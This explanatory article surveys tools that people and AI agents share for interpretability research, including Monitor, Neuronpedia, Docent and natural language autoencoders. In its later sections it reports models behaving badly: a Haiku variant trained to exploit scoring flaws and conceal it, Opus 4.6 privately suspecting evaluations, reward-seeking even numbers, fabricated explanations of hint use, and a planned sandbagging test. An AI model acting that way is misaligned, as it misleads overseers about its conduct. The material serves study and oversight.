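# Shared interfaces for interpretability work by people and AI agents

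## What people and agents share when they study a model together

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained AI model arrives at its outputs, mostly by examining the numbers inside the model as it runs. A large language model produces far too many of these numbers for anyone to read, so researchers use software to sort and summarise them. Since about 2023, that software has included other language models, which can describe what a part of the model responds to, write and run code for experiments, or read large sets of records and report on them.

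This work involves two models. The subject model is the one under study, and the agent is the one that helps study it. A program calls the agent repeatedly, feeds it the result of each step, and gives it tools such as a search function or a place to run code. A shared workspace is an interface where the person and the agent can both see, and usually both change, the same data, results and notes. A handoff is a point at which work passes from the person to the agent or back. Handoffs can take anything from a mouse click to an afternoon of explaining, and some go wrong without anybody noticing.

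### Inside the subject model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". A person would probably get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might have done the same or memorised a similar sentence during training, and its answer is consistent with either.

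A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Many of these layers contain neurons, simple units that each have a numerical value, called an activation, at every token. A typical neuron responds to several unrelated things rather than to a single concept such as Texas. The usual explanation, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) also gives, is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

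Researchers get around this by training an auxiliary network that expresses the activity in terms of new units, only a few of which are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder does this for the activations at one point in the model. A transcoder imitates what a layer of neurons computes, so it can take that layer's place. For Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues used a kind of transcoder with 30 million units. A feature is any unit inside the subject model that researchers treat as carrying a meaning. It can be a plain neuron or a direction, which is a particular pattern across many neurons that a sparse autoencoder or transcoder has learned.

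A label is a short plain-language description of what a feature, or a group of features, responds to or does. To write one, somebody looks at the snippets of text on which the feature is most active. If they are all about Texas, "Texas" is a reasonable label. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of features, and OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes an early attempt to automate it, in which GPT-4 wrote and scored labels for all 307,200 neurons of the older model GPT-2. The vast majority of the labels scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons got a label with a score of at least 0.8, and most of those were not very interesting. Even a high-scoring label of this kind describes only the text that goes with a neuron's activity, and leaves out what the activity does next. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which could be preparing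 a capital letter for the next word or counting sentences.

Attribution addresses the missing half. It is an estimate of how much a feature's activity contributed to a given output. An attribution graph extends the idea to the steps in between: it is a network of input tokens, features and outputs, joined by estimates of how strongly each influenced the next. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, the edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* has the weight

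$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source on this particular prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. With invented numbers: if a "Dallas" feature has activation 4 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has strength 0.5, the edge weighs 2. The edges that lead into a feature add up to its total input, so one can read off which sources account for it.

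Even a short prompt can produce a graph that is too large to read easily, with millions of edges. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%, but the pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers therefore group features that play a similar role into a supernode and treat it as one step. In the Dallas graph, one chain of supernodes runs from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", and another runs from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin".

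The graph describes a stand-in for the subject model, with transcoder features in place of its neurons, so it is only a hypothesis about the subject model itself. Steering tests this hypothesis by setting features to chosen values while the subject model runs and observing how its output changes. When Lindsey and colleagues turned down the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" features, taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, the answer became "Sacramento". These results are good evidence that the model uses an intermediate Texas step, though a more direct route from Dallas to Austin operates alongside it. The method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, including this one.

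### Records of what an agent did

Much of the work that people now share with agents concerns transcripts instead. A transcript is the full record of one run of an AI agent, including its messages, tool calls and results. The subject model is then itself an agent, and a separate agent helps people read what it did. This help is useful because a single transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, an overview from the non-profit lab Transluce. In *Introducing Docent*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) presented the lab's tool for searching transcripts for broken tasks and unexpected behaviour.

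Transcripts show a model's behaviour but not its internal computation. A transcript of the Dallas prompt would contain the question and the word "Austin", but not "Texas". A model that writes out its reasoning leaves more to read, but that reasoning is still output, and Lindsey and colleagues found steps that the text does not show. In his December 2024 talk *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt treated a model's learned representations and its observed behaviour as separate objects of study. This section covers both because going through a thousand transcripts with an agent involves the same handoffs as going through a thousand features.

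In transcript work, a judge is a language model that reads a text and decides whether it meets stated criteria. A rubric is the written criteria and decision procedure that the judge applies. In Docent, an analysis plan is a list of queries and model readings that the agent writes and the person can inspect before and after it runs.

### The handoffs that recur

Six of them turn up in nearly every investigation, whatever the material.

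1. Stating the question. "Does the model go through Texas?" is almost complete as it stands. "Why does the new version fail more often?" is not, until somebody has settled what counts as a failure and which runs to compare.
2. Narrowing the evidence. An algorithm or an agent picks the features or transcripts that anyone will look at. In a demonstration of Docent on a programming benchmark, the agent's query took 200 successful runs and a judge looked for cheating in those. Any cheating in a failed run was out of view from the start.
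3. Naming the findings. The agent proposes "Texas" for a group of features, or "gave up too early" for a group of failures, and the person accepts the name or disputes it.
4. Testing them. For features this usually means steering. For transcripts it may mean running a judge over runs that played no part in forming the idea.
5. Judging whether the result is sound. Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and supernodes before they measured the effects of steering, so that the results could not influence the names. They also give most weight to changes in the model's actual output, since their method guarantees some of the agreement between graph and experiment. An agent has to know about such things, or a person has to catch them.
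6. Carrying knowledge to the next session. Somebody has learned that one label is misleading and that one promising idea leads nowhere. The next session starts with that knowledge only if it sits somewhere the agent will read.

### Judging a handoff

A handoff can go well in one respect and badly in another, so it is worth asking four separate things about it.

How much a person must write down for an agent depends on the task. If the agent can see what the person has selected, clicking on the "Texas" supernode identifies the exact object without the person describing it. Questions about transcripts take more explanation. Transluce's user guide, *Docent Agent*, advises people to name the data fields, comparison and grouping they want, because the agent plans better when it knows what "failure" means in that collection. Open-ended research is even harder to explain. *You and Your Research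 Agent*, an account by the interpretability company Goodfire of several months' work with agents, says much of the necessary context is in chat threads, memories of ideas that had already failed, and intuitions built up over weeks with colleagues.

Whoever receives a result should be able to trace its provenance, the trail from a claim back to the data and steps that produced it. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that coding agents may misread data, make unjustified assumptions or pick out examples that suit a story, and that the signs of this are in hundreds of lines of logs, not in the finished output. Citations help, but they may not lead straight to the original data. In Docent, a reading step can cite only the items that went directly into its prompt, so a summary of summaries cites the summaries, and the reader has to go back through the earlier steps to reach a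 transcript.

When a label is wrong, the person may be able to correct it directly, or may have to describe the error to the agent and wait for a new version. The second route adds another handoff, where the person's description could be misunderstood.

A correction saved as a new label in a shared database is available to the next person or agent who uses it, but a correction made in a chat may be lost by the next day. Goodfire considers the lack of long-term memory one of the crucial limitations of current agents, and doubts that even the best file of standing instructions can make up for it.

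### Four ways to arrange the workspace

In Monitor, a Transluce tool for examining a model's individual answers, a person and an AI assistant see the same neurons with the same labels, and the person can steer the neurons they find. The labels come from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which describes using a small fine-tuned model to label every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta. On automated metrics, the labels were about as good as a human expert's.

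Neuronpedia, a public website, is closer to a reference work. People browse and search more than 50 million features, most of which a model has already labeled, and they can add to those labels or replace them. The page for one feature of a Llama model, for example, shows the label "references to specific individuals and their relationships or history", written by GPT-4o-mini, with no score and a button to generate another label. Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that an early version of the site, designed as a game, collected over 10,000 explanations from users, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. The person and the model don't need to work at the same time, and they share only what is on the page.

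Docent has used a third arrangement since 2026. A person asks a coding agent such as Claude Code a question, and the agent writes a script, which appears on a web page as an analysis plan. There the person can examine each step and, if the settings require it, approve the model readings before they run. Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, the tool's documentation, describes the page as read-only, so a person who wants a different step tells the coding agent or changes the script.

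Scribe, Goodfire's research agent, works in a notebook, a document that holds code, results and commentary in separate cells and keeps data and models loaded from one cell to the next. The agent can run a few cells, stop to discuss the output, and then continue. The person can run cells in the same notebook. Scribe connects to the notebook through a tool server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. The server offers actions, such as running a cell, and the agent's software discovers and calls them in a standard way, as Real Python's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* explains.

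These tools are all recent. OpenAI published neuron labels written by GPT-4 in May 2023, and Neuronpedia began that summer with OpenAI's data. Choi and colleagues released the labels that Monitor uses on 23 October 2024. The first version of Docent followed on 24 March 2025, Anthropic's two papers on attribution graphs came out three days later, and Neuronpedia became open source on 31 March. In June 2025, Neuronpedia announced a tool for making attribution graphs on its blog, *The Residual Stream*. Goodfire described Scribe on 2 October 2025, and Transluce introduced analysis plans on 17 June 2026.

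## Finding which neurons shaped an answer with Monitor

When a subject model gives an odd answer, Monitor helps a user find which of the model's neurons pushed it toward that answer. Meng, Huang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) introduced the tool in a Transluce report of the same name. In their main example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often wrongly picks 9.11 when asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger.

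### One session, step by step

The person types the question into a chat, and Llama gives the wrong answer. Monitor lists neurons with their labels, and the person can rank them by activation or by attribution. Ranking by activation puts the neurons that respond most strongly to the text first. To rank by attribution, the person selects the part of the answer that looks wrong, and Monitor puts the neurons that contributed most to it first.

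Monitor calculates the attribution of a neuron *n* as

$$\text{attribution}_n = a_n \times \frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial a_n}$$

where $a_n$ is the neuron's activation and $p(y)$ is the probability that the subject model assigned to the selected output $y$. The second factor is a gradient, which measures how fast the logarithm of that probability rises or falls when the activation changes slightly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron has activation 3 and a gradient of 0.2. Its attribution is 0.6. Taken as a forecast, this means that switching the neuron off would lower the log-probability by 0.6, which multiplies the probability by about 0.55. If Llama gave "9.11" a probability of 60% before, it would now give it 33%. Another neuron might have activation 8 and a gradient of only 0.01. It would rank high by activation, but its attribution is 0.08, and removing it should change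 very little.

The formula has the same form as the edge weight in an attribution graph, but uses a gradient instead of a connection strength. A gradient describes the effect of small changes around the current value, but switching a neuron off is often a large change. The forecast can therefore be wrong for one neuron, and further off when several hundred are switched off at once, so the ranking is a guide to which neurons are worth testing.

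A ranked list of neurons is long and repetitive, so Monitor includes what Transluce calls an AI linter. (In programming, a linter marks suspicious lines of code.) An embedding model turns each neuron's label into a list of numbers, so that labels with similar meanings are close together. A clustering algorithm groups the labels that are close, a language model names each group, and a filter removes the groups that are unlikely to help. The person gets a short list of named clusters. For the decimal question, these include Bible verses, which have no obvious connection to comparing two numbers.

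The person then has to work out alone that chapter 9, verse 11 comes after chapter 9, verse 8, just as 11 September comes after 8 September. If Llama is treating the numbers as verse references or dates, its answer that 9.11 is bigger fits their order, but not the decimals it was asked to compare.

To test this idea, the person types a phrase such as "Bible verses" and asks Monitor to suppress that concept. Monitor finds the 500 neurons whose labels best match the phrase, out of about 459,000 in Llama, and sets their activations to zero while Llama answers again. If the idea is right, the new answer should be 9.8.

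Both the clusters and the 500 neurons depend on the text of the labels. Two neurons that respond to the same pattern of digits will land in different clusters if one label mentions calendars and the other scripture. A neuron with a wrong label may be mistakenly left out of the set that the person switches off, or mistakenly included in it. If the answer changes, the change can be attributed only to the set as a whole, because some of the 500 neurons may have been inactive on this prompt and a few may have caused the entire change.

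### Does removing Bible verses fix the arithmetic?

One corrected answer is weak evidence, because a model that is nearly evenly split between two answers can switch after almost any disturbance. The Transluce team therefore tested Llama on 1,280 questions of the same type, each comparing two decimals that share a whole-number part. Llama got 55% right, not much better than guessing. It got 76% right with the Bible-verse neurons removed, compared with 54% to 57% with random neurons removed.

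Chance alone can move a score on 1,280 questions by a point or two, so the random removals had no visible effect, and the 21-point rise is much too large to be an accident. The team also removed the neurons for Bible verses and other suspected concepts together, which gave a score of 77% according to the report's text and 79% according to its figure. Either way, the improvement over removing the Bible-verse neurons alone is about as small as the discrepancy between those two numbers, so it is weak evidence that removing the other neurons helped further.

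The experiment shows that these 500 neurons matter to the mistake, but it is less clear that they matter because they are about the Bible. The team notes other possible explanations. Many of the neurons may respond to any two numbers separated by a punctuation mark, and Bible verses may have been the most common example in the texts behind their labels. Software versions also follow this pattern, and version 9.11 comes after version 9.8. Random neurons are also a fairly weak comparison, since most neurons do little on any given prompt. A stronger test would remove 500 neurons that are just as active on these questions but have labels about something else.

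The team also warns that the linter returns some clusters that seem irrelevant, such as climbing, and that the result may be overfitted. The researchers found the suspect neurons by looking at comparisons of this type and then measured the improvement on the same type, so those neurons might not help with other numerical questions.

This investigation used a small model from July 2024. It is a useful worked example, but it doesn't show whether current models can compare decimals.

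Transluce returned to the same mistake a year later with a different tool. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to answer questions about Llama's activations. When they asked it which non-numerical concepts Llama was considering, it mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time. Features with date-related labels were among the most active in over 90% of cases. This supports the idea that Llama represents the numbers partly as dates. It is weaker evidence that the dates cause the error, because "9.11" looks like a date whether or not Llama goes on to answer correctly, so the evidence about the cause still comes from the steering experiment.

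### What the person hands over, and what stays behind

Monitor makes it easy to narrow the evidence. The user selects part of the answer and gets back a few named clusters out of 459,000 neurons, without having to describe anything. The evidence behind a cluster is also easy to trace, because the user can open the cluster to see its neurons and the example texts on which each neuron was most active. Someone who doubts that a neuron relates to Bible verses can read those texts and decide.

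Steering is just as quick, because a typed phrase replaces the code that a researcher would otherwise write to find the neurons and intervene on them. The result appears as an ordinary answer in the chat. A wrong guess takes little time, so the person can try several. But somebody who tries ten phrases on one question has a good chance of finding one that changes the answer, so a success can be misleading if nobody counts the attempts.

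Forming a hypothesis is awkward because the linter only names the clusters, and the person has to work out why a cluster about scripture would lead to a wrong answer about decimals. Somebody who has never looked up a Bible verse might pass over the most useful cluster. The opposite mistake, inventing a reason for a cluster, is probably more common because a clear name makes it easy. For example, a cluster about climbing could be explained by American rock-climbing grades, which run 5.9, 5.10, 5.11, the order that would mislead Llama. Only a test on many questions, not the list of clusters, can distinguish this explanation from the one about Bible verses.

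In a LessWrong comment on Transluce's launch letter, an outside user described asking Llama how many times the letter r occurs in "berry". Llama answered zero. Monitor showed clusters about currency and Indian cities, and the user guessed that Llama was reading "rs" as the abbreviation for rupees. After the user suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly answered two. The user had already spent some time on letter-counting errors with sparse autoencoders, so Monitor was helpful here. But this is only one corrected answer about one word, and the test did not include the random removals that made the decimal result convincing.

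### Monitor's present state

People can still run Monitor themselves using Transluce's *observatory* (2024), the public code repository for the interface and the neuron labels. According to its instructions, they need accounts with OpenAI and Anthropic and access to the Llama model. In summer 2026, Transluce's GitHub page showed that the repository was last updated on 16 March 2026 and Docent on 28 July. By November, the menu on Transluce's *Research* page listed Docent as the only product. Transluce seems to have left Monitor available while putting its effort elsewhere.

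Neurons have become more popular again after a period in which many researchers preferred sparse autoencoders and transcoders. At Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are sparse and predictable and can have concise descriptions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, where they report that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

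Shone and Dunlap also choose neurons much as Monitor does. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picks them using their descriptions, the passages that activate them and what they contribute to the output. Steering models with the chosen neurons worked about as well as methods that need training. Using the neurons to detect harmful text worked better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These results give some support to Monitor's way of turning a typed phrase into a set of neurons, for which the evidence in 2024 was mainly a few demonstrations. The same month, Neuronpedia added 8.6 million neurons from nine models, so people are no longer limited to looking up neurons in one version of Llama.

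### Tools that put activations into words

Monitor shows a person labelled neurons, and the person has to combine the labels into an explanation. Newer tools generate the explanation by feeding the subject model's activations into another language model trained to describe them or answer questions about them.

Anthropic's list of publications describes its December 2025 work on activation oracles as training language models to answer questions about their own activations in natural language. A person can ask what language a text is in, or whether the model is aware that somebody is testing it. They don't have to interpret clusters to get an answer, but they also have nothing to open and inspect.

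Predictive Concept Decoders, the tool used to re-examine the decimal mistake, are designed to answer questions about a model in plain language while letting people trace each answer back to the model's activations. They have two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the activations at one layer of Llama, the subject model, and reduces them at each token to the 16 most active of 32,768 learned features. The decoder, a copy of Llama with some extra training, receives only those features and the person's question. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so the question can't influence which features it selects. Both parts are trained on ordinary web text, with the decoder predicting the next 16 tokens of a passage from the features of the previous 16. The decoder alone is then trained further on questions about what the subject model has assumed about a user.

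A person can look up the features that the decoder had to work with for any answer it gives. Huang and colleagues demonstrate this on refusals. They gave Llama 50 harmful requests, such as how to build a bomb, and it refused, typically citing the user's safety. They then asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself. About half of the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active features had a label mentioning legal contexts, which they treat as independent support for the answers about liability.

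That support is weaker than 48 out of 50 suggests. The label lists full stops first, and also covers formal contexts, responsibility and future events. A feature that responds to full stops would be active on a great many requests, harmful or not. Unlike an activation oracle, the trail gave a person something to read and question, though reading it took some care. It also stops at the decoder's input, so a person can see which features were available to the decoder but not which ones it used.

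Restricting the decoder to 16 features, so that a person can trace its answer back to them, can also make the answer less accurate. Huang and colleagues asked Llama for large prime numbers and included the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When they then asked Llama whether it had used any shortcuts, it tended to make up a clever mathematical trick. The decoder was much better at revealing the hint, and it did best when the researchers removed the restriction and let it read the full activations. The same change more than tripled its performance on one type of jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into giving harmful instructions. On another type, the restricted version did best, identifying the harmful action in 50% of cases, while every other method was below 30%.

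### Anthropic's natural language autoencoders

With both of these tools, the person still has to think of the right question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic that needs no question. It uses two copies of the subject model. The first receives a single activation vector $h$, taken at one token, and writes a few short paragraphs $z$ about it. The second sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the average error

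$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{h}(z)$ is the rebuilt vector. The idea is that a text from which one can recover the activation must contain much of the information in it. The authors score this on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. Their autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This error does not measure whether the text is true, or even readable. The readable style comes from the start of training, when both copies learn from short analyses by Claude Opus 4.5. Opus wrote these from the original passages, guessing what a model would be "thinking about" where each one ends. The authors acknowledge that this brings in unknown biases. The form of the finished explanations, and perhaps some of their content, therefore began as another model's guesses.

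The best example of the method's value is a problem that nobody would have known to ask about. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such transcript, the explanations mentioned Russian long before the first Russian word of the reply, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In five transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations repeatedly named the language the model would switch to and rarely named others. The researchers suspected that somebody had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but left the responses in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the data.

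In Monitor, a person would have had to notice a suspicious cluster and work out what it meant, whereas here the explanations nearly stated the hypothesis. They are also stronger evidence because nobody had mentioned Russian. If a researcher asks an activation oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian, a "yes" could just be a plausible guess based on the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question shifted their oracles' scores by around 10%. One oracle, when asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, confidently gave an unrelated theory about memorable brand names.

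### What a reader can still trace

The explanations are often wrong about details. One explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a historical source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can catch such mistakes by checking the passage, but they have no text to check for claims about what the model suspects or intends, which are worded just as confidently. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, so more training of this kind may not solve the problem.

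A Monitor cluster leads back to particular neurons and their example texts. An explanation leads back only to one activation vector, and the authors say it is impossible to tell which part of the vector produced which phrase. The model that writes the text could also draw conclusions of its own and describe something that the activation does not contain. To make up for this, the authors use several indirect checks:

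- They trust general themes more than specific details, which are more often false.
- They trust a claim more if it comes up at several neighbouring tokens, since true claims recur more often.
- They delete a claim and see how much worse the rebuilt activation gets. True claims matter more on average, but the difference is too noisy to settle any single case.
- They compare the explanation with another method. When Opus 4.6 reported the correct sum, 491, although a rigged calculator had returned 492, the explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance. An attribution graph also showed features for "ends with 91" active while the model was reading the question.

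A person can also steer the model here by editing text. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 tends to end the rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the explanation at the end of that line to describe a mouse, with cheese in place of carrots. They turned the old and new versions back into activations and pushed the model in the direction of the difference between them. The model then wrote about a mouse, but only about half the time, and some of the results were garbled.

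A second edit is better evidence. Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number, but its instructions indicated that even numbers would be rewarded, and it gave even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made it answer with odd numbers much more often. The edit never mentioned odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by making a word more likely, as the mouse edit might have. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and attempts to reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface failed.

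Editing a sentence in an explanation is about as easy for a person as typing "Bible verses" into Monitor, but the resulting change is harder to inspect. It is spread across the whole activation, whereas Monitor changes a known set of neurons, each with its own label.

An explanation runs to about 500 tokens and covers a single token of the original, so a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens of explanation. The researchers consider it impractical to go much beyond that length, so somebody again has to choose which parts to read. In one study, they looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test, using explanations at 50 random tokens per transcript. They found signs in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model never wrote down any such suspicion. On an evaluation about blackmail, though, this method found less than simply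 reading the model's output did. The 50 tokens had mostly missed the short passage where the model stated its suspicion openly, and explanations at tokens right next to that passage did not show it either.

One solution is to let an agent do the reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that others had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. With the explanations, the agent could find the root cause without seeing any of the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The explanations helped the agent see what the model's odd behaviours had in common, a step that Monitor leaves to the person, but did not lead it to many more of the individual behaviours. Success depended on reading the right layer, because explanations from a later layer mentioned specific biases but never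 the underlying motive.

### How far to rely on the text

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within 18 months. One reason is a concern that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only their outputs and written reasoning will miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without showing its reasoning. Lindsey concludes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly, which include these text tools. Natural language autoencoders still need improvement and evaluation because, although their explanations are good at suggesting where a problem might lie, a person who wants to report a finding needs a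 second method to confirm it.

Other researchers are trying to produce readable output that is less likely to contain fabrications. The Jacobian lens lists words for the concepts that a model represents at a given layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that still uses only one linear map per layer. A linear map cannot produce a made-up story about brand names, but it can return spurious words, which the new version filters out. The person still has to work out how the listed words are connected, much as with Monitor's clusters.

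Transluce has proposed a different solution, in which the assistant's answer comes with a test that anyone can run. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, imagines a person asking when a model sandbags, or deliberately performs below its ability. The assistant would turn the question into a short Python program. The program gives the model the same tasks with and without a notice that this is a safety evaluation, has a judge rate the replies from 0 to 10, and checks whether the average rating drops by more than 1.5 points when the notice is included. The assistant would then propose a type of task for which this happens, and the person could run the program to check the claim. This was a research plan as of July 2026. If it works, the person won't have to trust the assistant's description of the model, but they will have to decide whether a 1.5-point drop on that judge's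 scale is what they meant by sandbagging.

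## Checking and correcting the label of a single feature

Monitor uses labels to group and search neurons, so a wrong label can lead an investigation to the wrong neurons. People usually check labels one at a time in a feature browser, a website that shows each feature's label next to the evidence for it.

### Reading a feature's page

On Neuronpedia, one feature has two labels: "terms related to scoring and evaluation metrics" and "'score' or 'scores'". The page also lists the feature's promoted outputs, the tokens it makes more likely to come next. Most are forms of "score", but the list also includes "card" and "heet", presumably as the endings of "scorecard" and "scoresheet". These outputs fit a feature for the word "score" better than a feature for evaluation in general, so the narrower label is probably more accurate.

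The person also reads passages on which the feature is active. Feature browsers tend to show the strongest activations first, and these can be misleading. In a study of feature labels for the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, a mentored research programme, Parkhamchuk and Payne found that the strongest activations often look like one clean pattern, while the weaker ones, more than 98% of the total, are much noisier.

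New sentences are a better test, because the person can choose ones that could prove the label wrong. *Announcing Neuronpedia* demonstrates this with a feature that seems to be about Star Wars. The feature responds to the names in a new sentence about Obi-Wan and Palpatine. A sentence about Star Trek would be more informative, because if the feature responds to that too, the label "Star Wars" is too narrow.

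Another feature on Neuronpedia, from a Llama model, has two labels. One is "the", and the other is a longer sentence that includes "key Christian doctrinal terms". Testing the feature on a recipe full of the word "the" and a Bible verse without it should distinguish between the labels. If the feature is inactive on both texts, it may respond to "the" only in religious writing, which would make each label partly right.

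Finally, the person can set the feature to a high value and read what the model writes. This can reveal that a feature that seemed to respond to certain words instead helps the model produce the word that follows them. The person then keeps the label or writes a better one.

### What people and agents can each do

According to *SAE Features*, Neuronpedia's guide to these pages, people can add their own labels, vote for existing ones, comment on the feature, and click on a score to see how a model arrived at it. They can also request a new automatic label and choose the method and model. The page for the Llama feature shows that o4-mini wrote the label about Christian terms at a user's request. Both the correction and the older label stay on the page, so the next visitor has to compare them again unless somebody has voted or explained the choice in a comment.

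An agent can do the same work through code, since Neuronpedia makes all its functions available that way. The person only has to give the agent the feature's identifier, which consists of the model, the dictionary (the set of features that one sparse autoencoder has learned) and the feature's number.

Requesting a label takes judgement, because each method gives the explainer, the model that writes the label, different evidence. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, describes a feature that Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled "citation numbers" when it was given only the strongest activations. A newer method also lists the tokens that come straight after those activations. For this feature they were all "8", and the new label was "say 8". The newer method also gives the explainer the outputs that the feature promotes, which changed another feature's label from a confused mix of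 locations, political words and code to "cities". According to *np_max-act-logits*, Neuronpedia's settings page for this method, the explainer receives only 24 tokens around each strongest activation, so it could miss patterns that run through a longer text. Lin had not yet found a case of this.

### How a label gets its score

Automatic scoring tests a label by using it to predict the feature's activations. In the method OpenAI introduced in 2023, a second model, the simulator, reads the label and a new text and estimates how active the feature is at each token. The score is the correlation between these estimates and the real activations, where 1 is perfect and 0 means the label did not help predict them.

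Choi and colleagues used this method to choose labels as well as to grade them. For each neuron in Llama, their explainer proposed 25 labels. A simulator tested each label on the 20 passages with the highest activations and five random passages, and the pipeline kept the label with the best score. Scores can vary widely between labels for the same neuron. For a neuron that responds to the letters "ab" inside words, as in "stab" and "LAB", five sampled labels scored between 0.01 and 0.86. The process cost about $0.046 per neuron.

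The chosen labels scored 0.61 on average, and a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron and could revise a label after seeing its score. In OpenAI's work the year before, people's labels had scored higher than GPT-4's. Some of the machine's lead may come from the simulator, which Choi and colleagues had trained on similar machine-written labels. They warn that such a simulator can learn connections between labels and activations that make no sense to a person. With a simulator that had no such training, the machine's labels scored 0.38 and the expert's 0.34.

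Simulation is slow, so many researchers use a simpler test. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the method behind Delphi, a software library from the research group EleutherAI. In detection, a model called the scorer reads the label and decides whether a whole passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it sees a passage with some tokens highlighted and decides whether the label describes those tokens. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz*, which documents the site's version of fuzzing, gives a formula that works for either test:

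$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{P} + \frac{TN}{N}\right)$$

Here $P$ is the number of passages on which the feature is active, and $TP$ is how many of them the scorer gets right. $N$ and $TN$ are the corresponding counts for passages on which the feature is inactive.

Suppose a feature responds to the phrases "so far", "thus far" and "to date". The scorer gets 100 active passages, of which 88 contain "so far", and 100 inactive ones, of which two contain "so far away". With the label "the phrase 'so far'", a careful scorer classifies 88 of the active passages and 98 of the inactive ones correctly, for a score of 0.93. With all three phrases in the label, it classifies all 100 active passages and 98 of the inactive ones correctly, for a score of 0.99. A scorer that answers "yes" every time gets 0.5. Leaving two of the three phrases out of the label therefore lowers a careful scorer's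 score by only 0.06.

### Delphi, an agent and human experts

Parkhamchuk and Payne started by looking for mistakes in Delphi's labels. They took the first 50 features from a dictionary for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, and wrote a human label for each as a comparison. A good label had to cover most of the feature's activity, take no more than two short sentences, hold up on unusual cases, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the output. Of Delphi's 50 labels, 19 failed:

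- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the input of a feature that is better explained by its effect on the output.
- Two were factually wrong. One read "short substrings" for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u".
- Three were unclear or too long, including one that took 89 words to list days and times.

The 38% failure rate is therefore not the rate of false labels, and it depends on the researchers' judgement. It is also imprecise because it comes from only 50 features, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 52%.

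They then built an agent to do better, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and a set of tools modelled on what a person can do on Neuronpedia. The agent could sample both weak and strong activations, look at promoted outputs, steer the model, and score its own label. The most useful tool let it test a hypothesis on passages it wrote. For one feature, it wrote sentences about music videos and found that the feature responds to recorded evidence rather than to the word "video". Another tool saved observations. Without it, the agent tended to lose track of what it had found early in a long run.

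Parkhamchuk and Payne considered giving the agent a notebook where it could run any code. They chose fixed tools because they expected code generation to be slower and more expensive, and because a list of tool calls is easier for a person to read and debug. They didn't test the notebook, so the study doesn't show whether fixed tools were the better choice. Even with fixed tools, the agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, at least eight times as much as a label from Choi and colleagues' pipeline. Labelling all 16,384 features in this dictionary would therefore cost between about $6,400 and $28,000.

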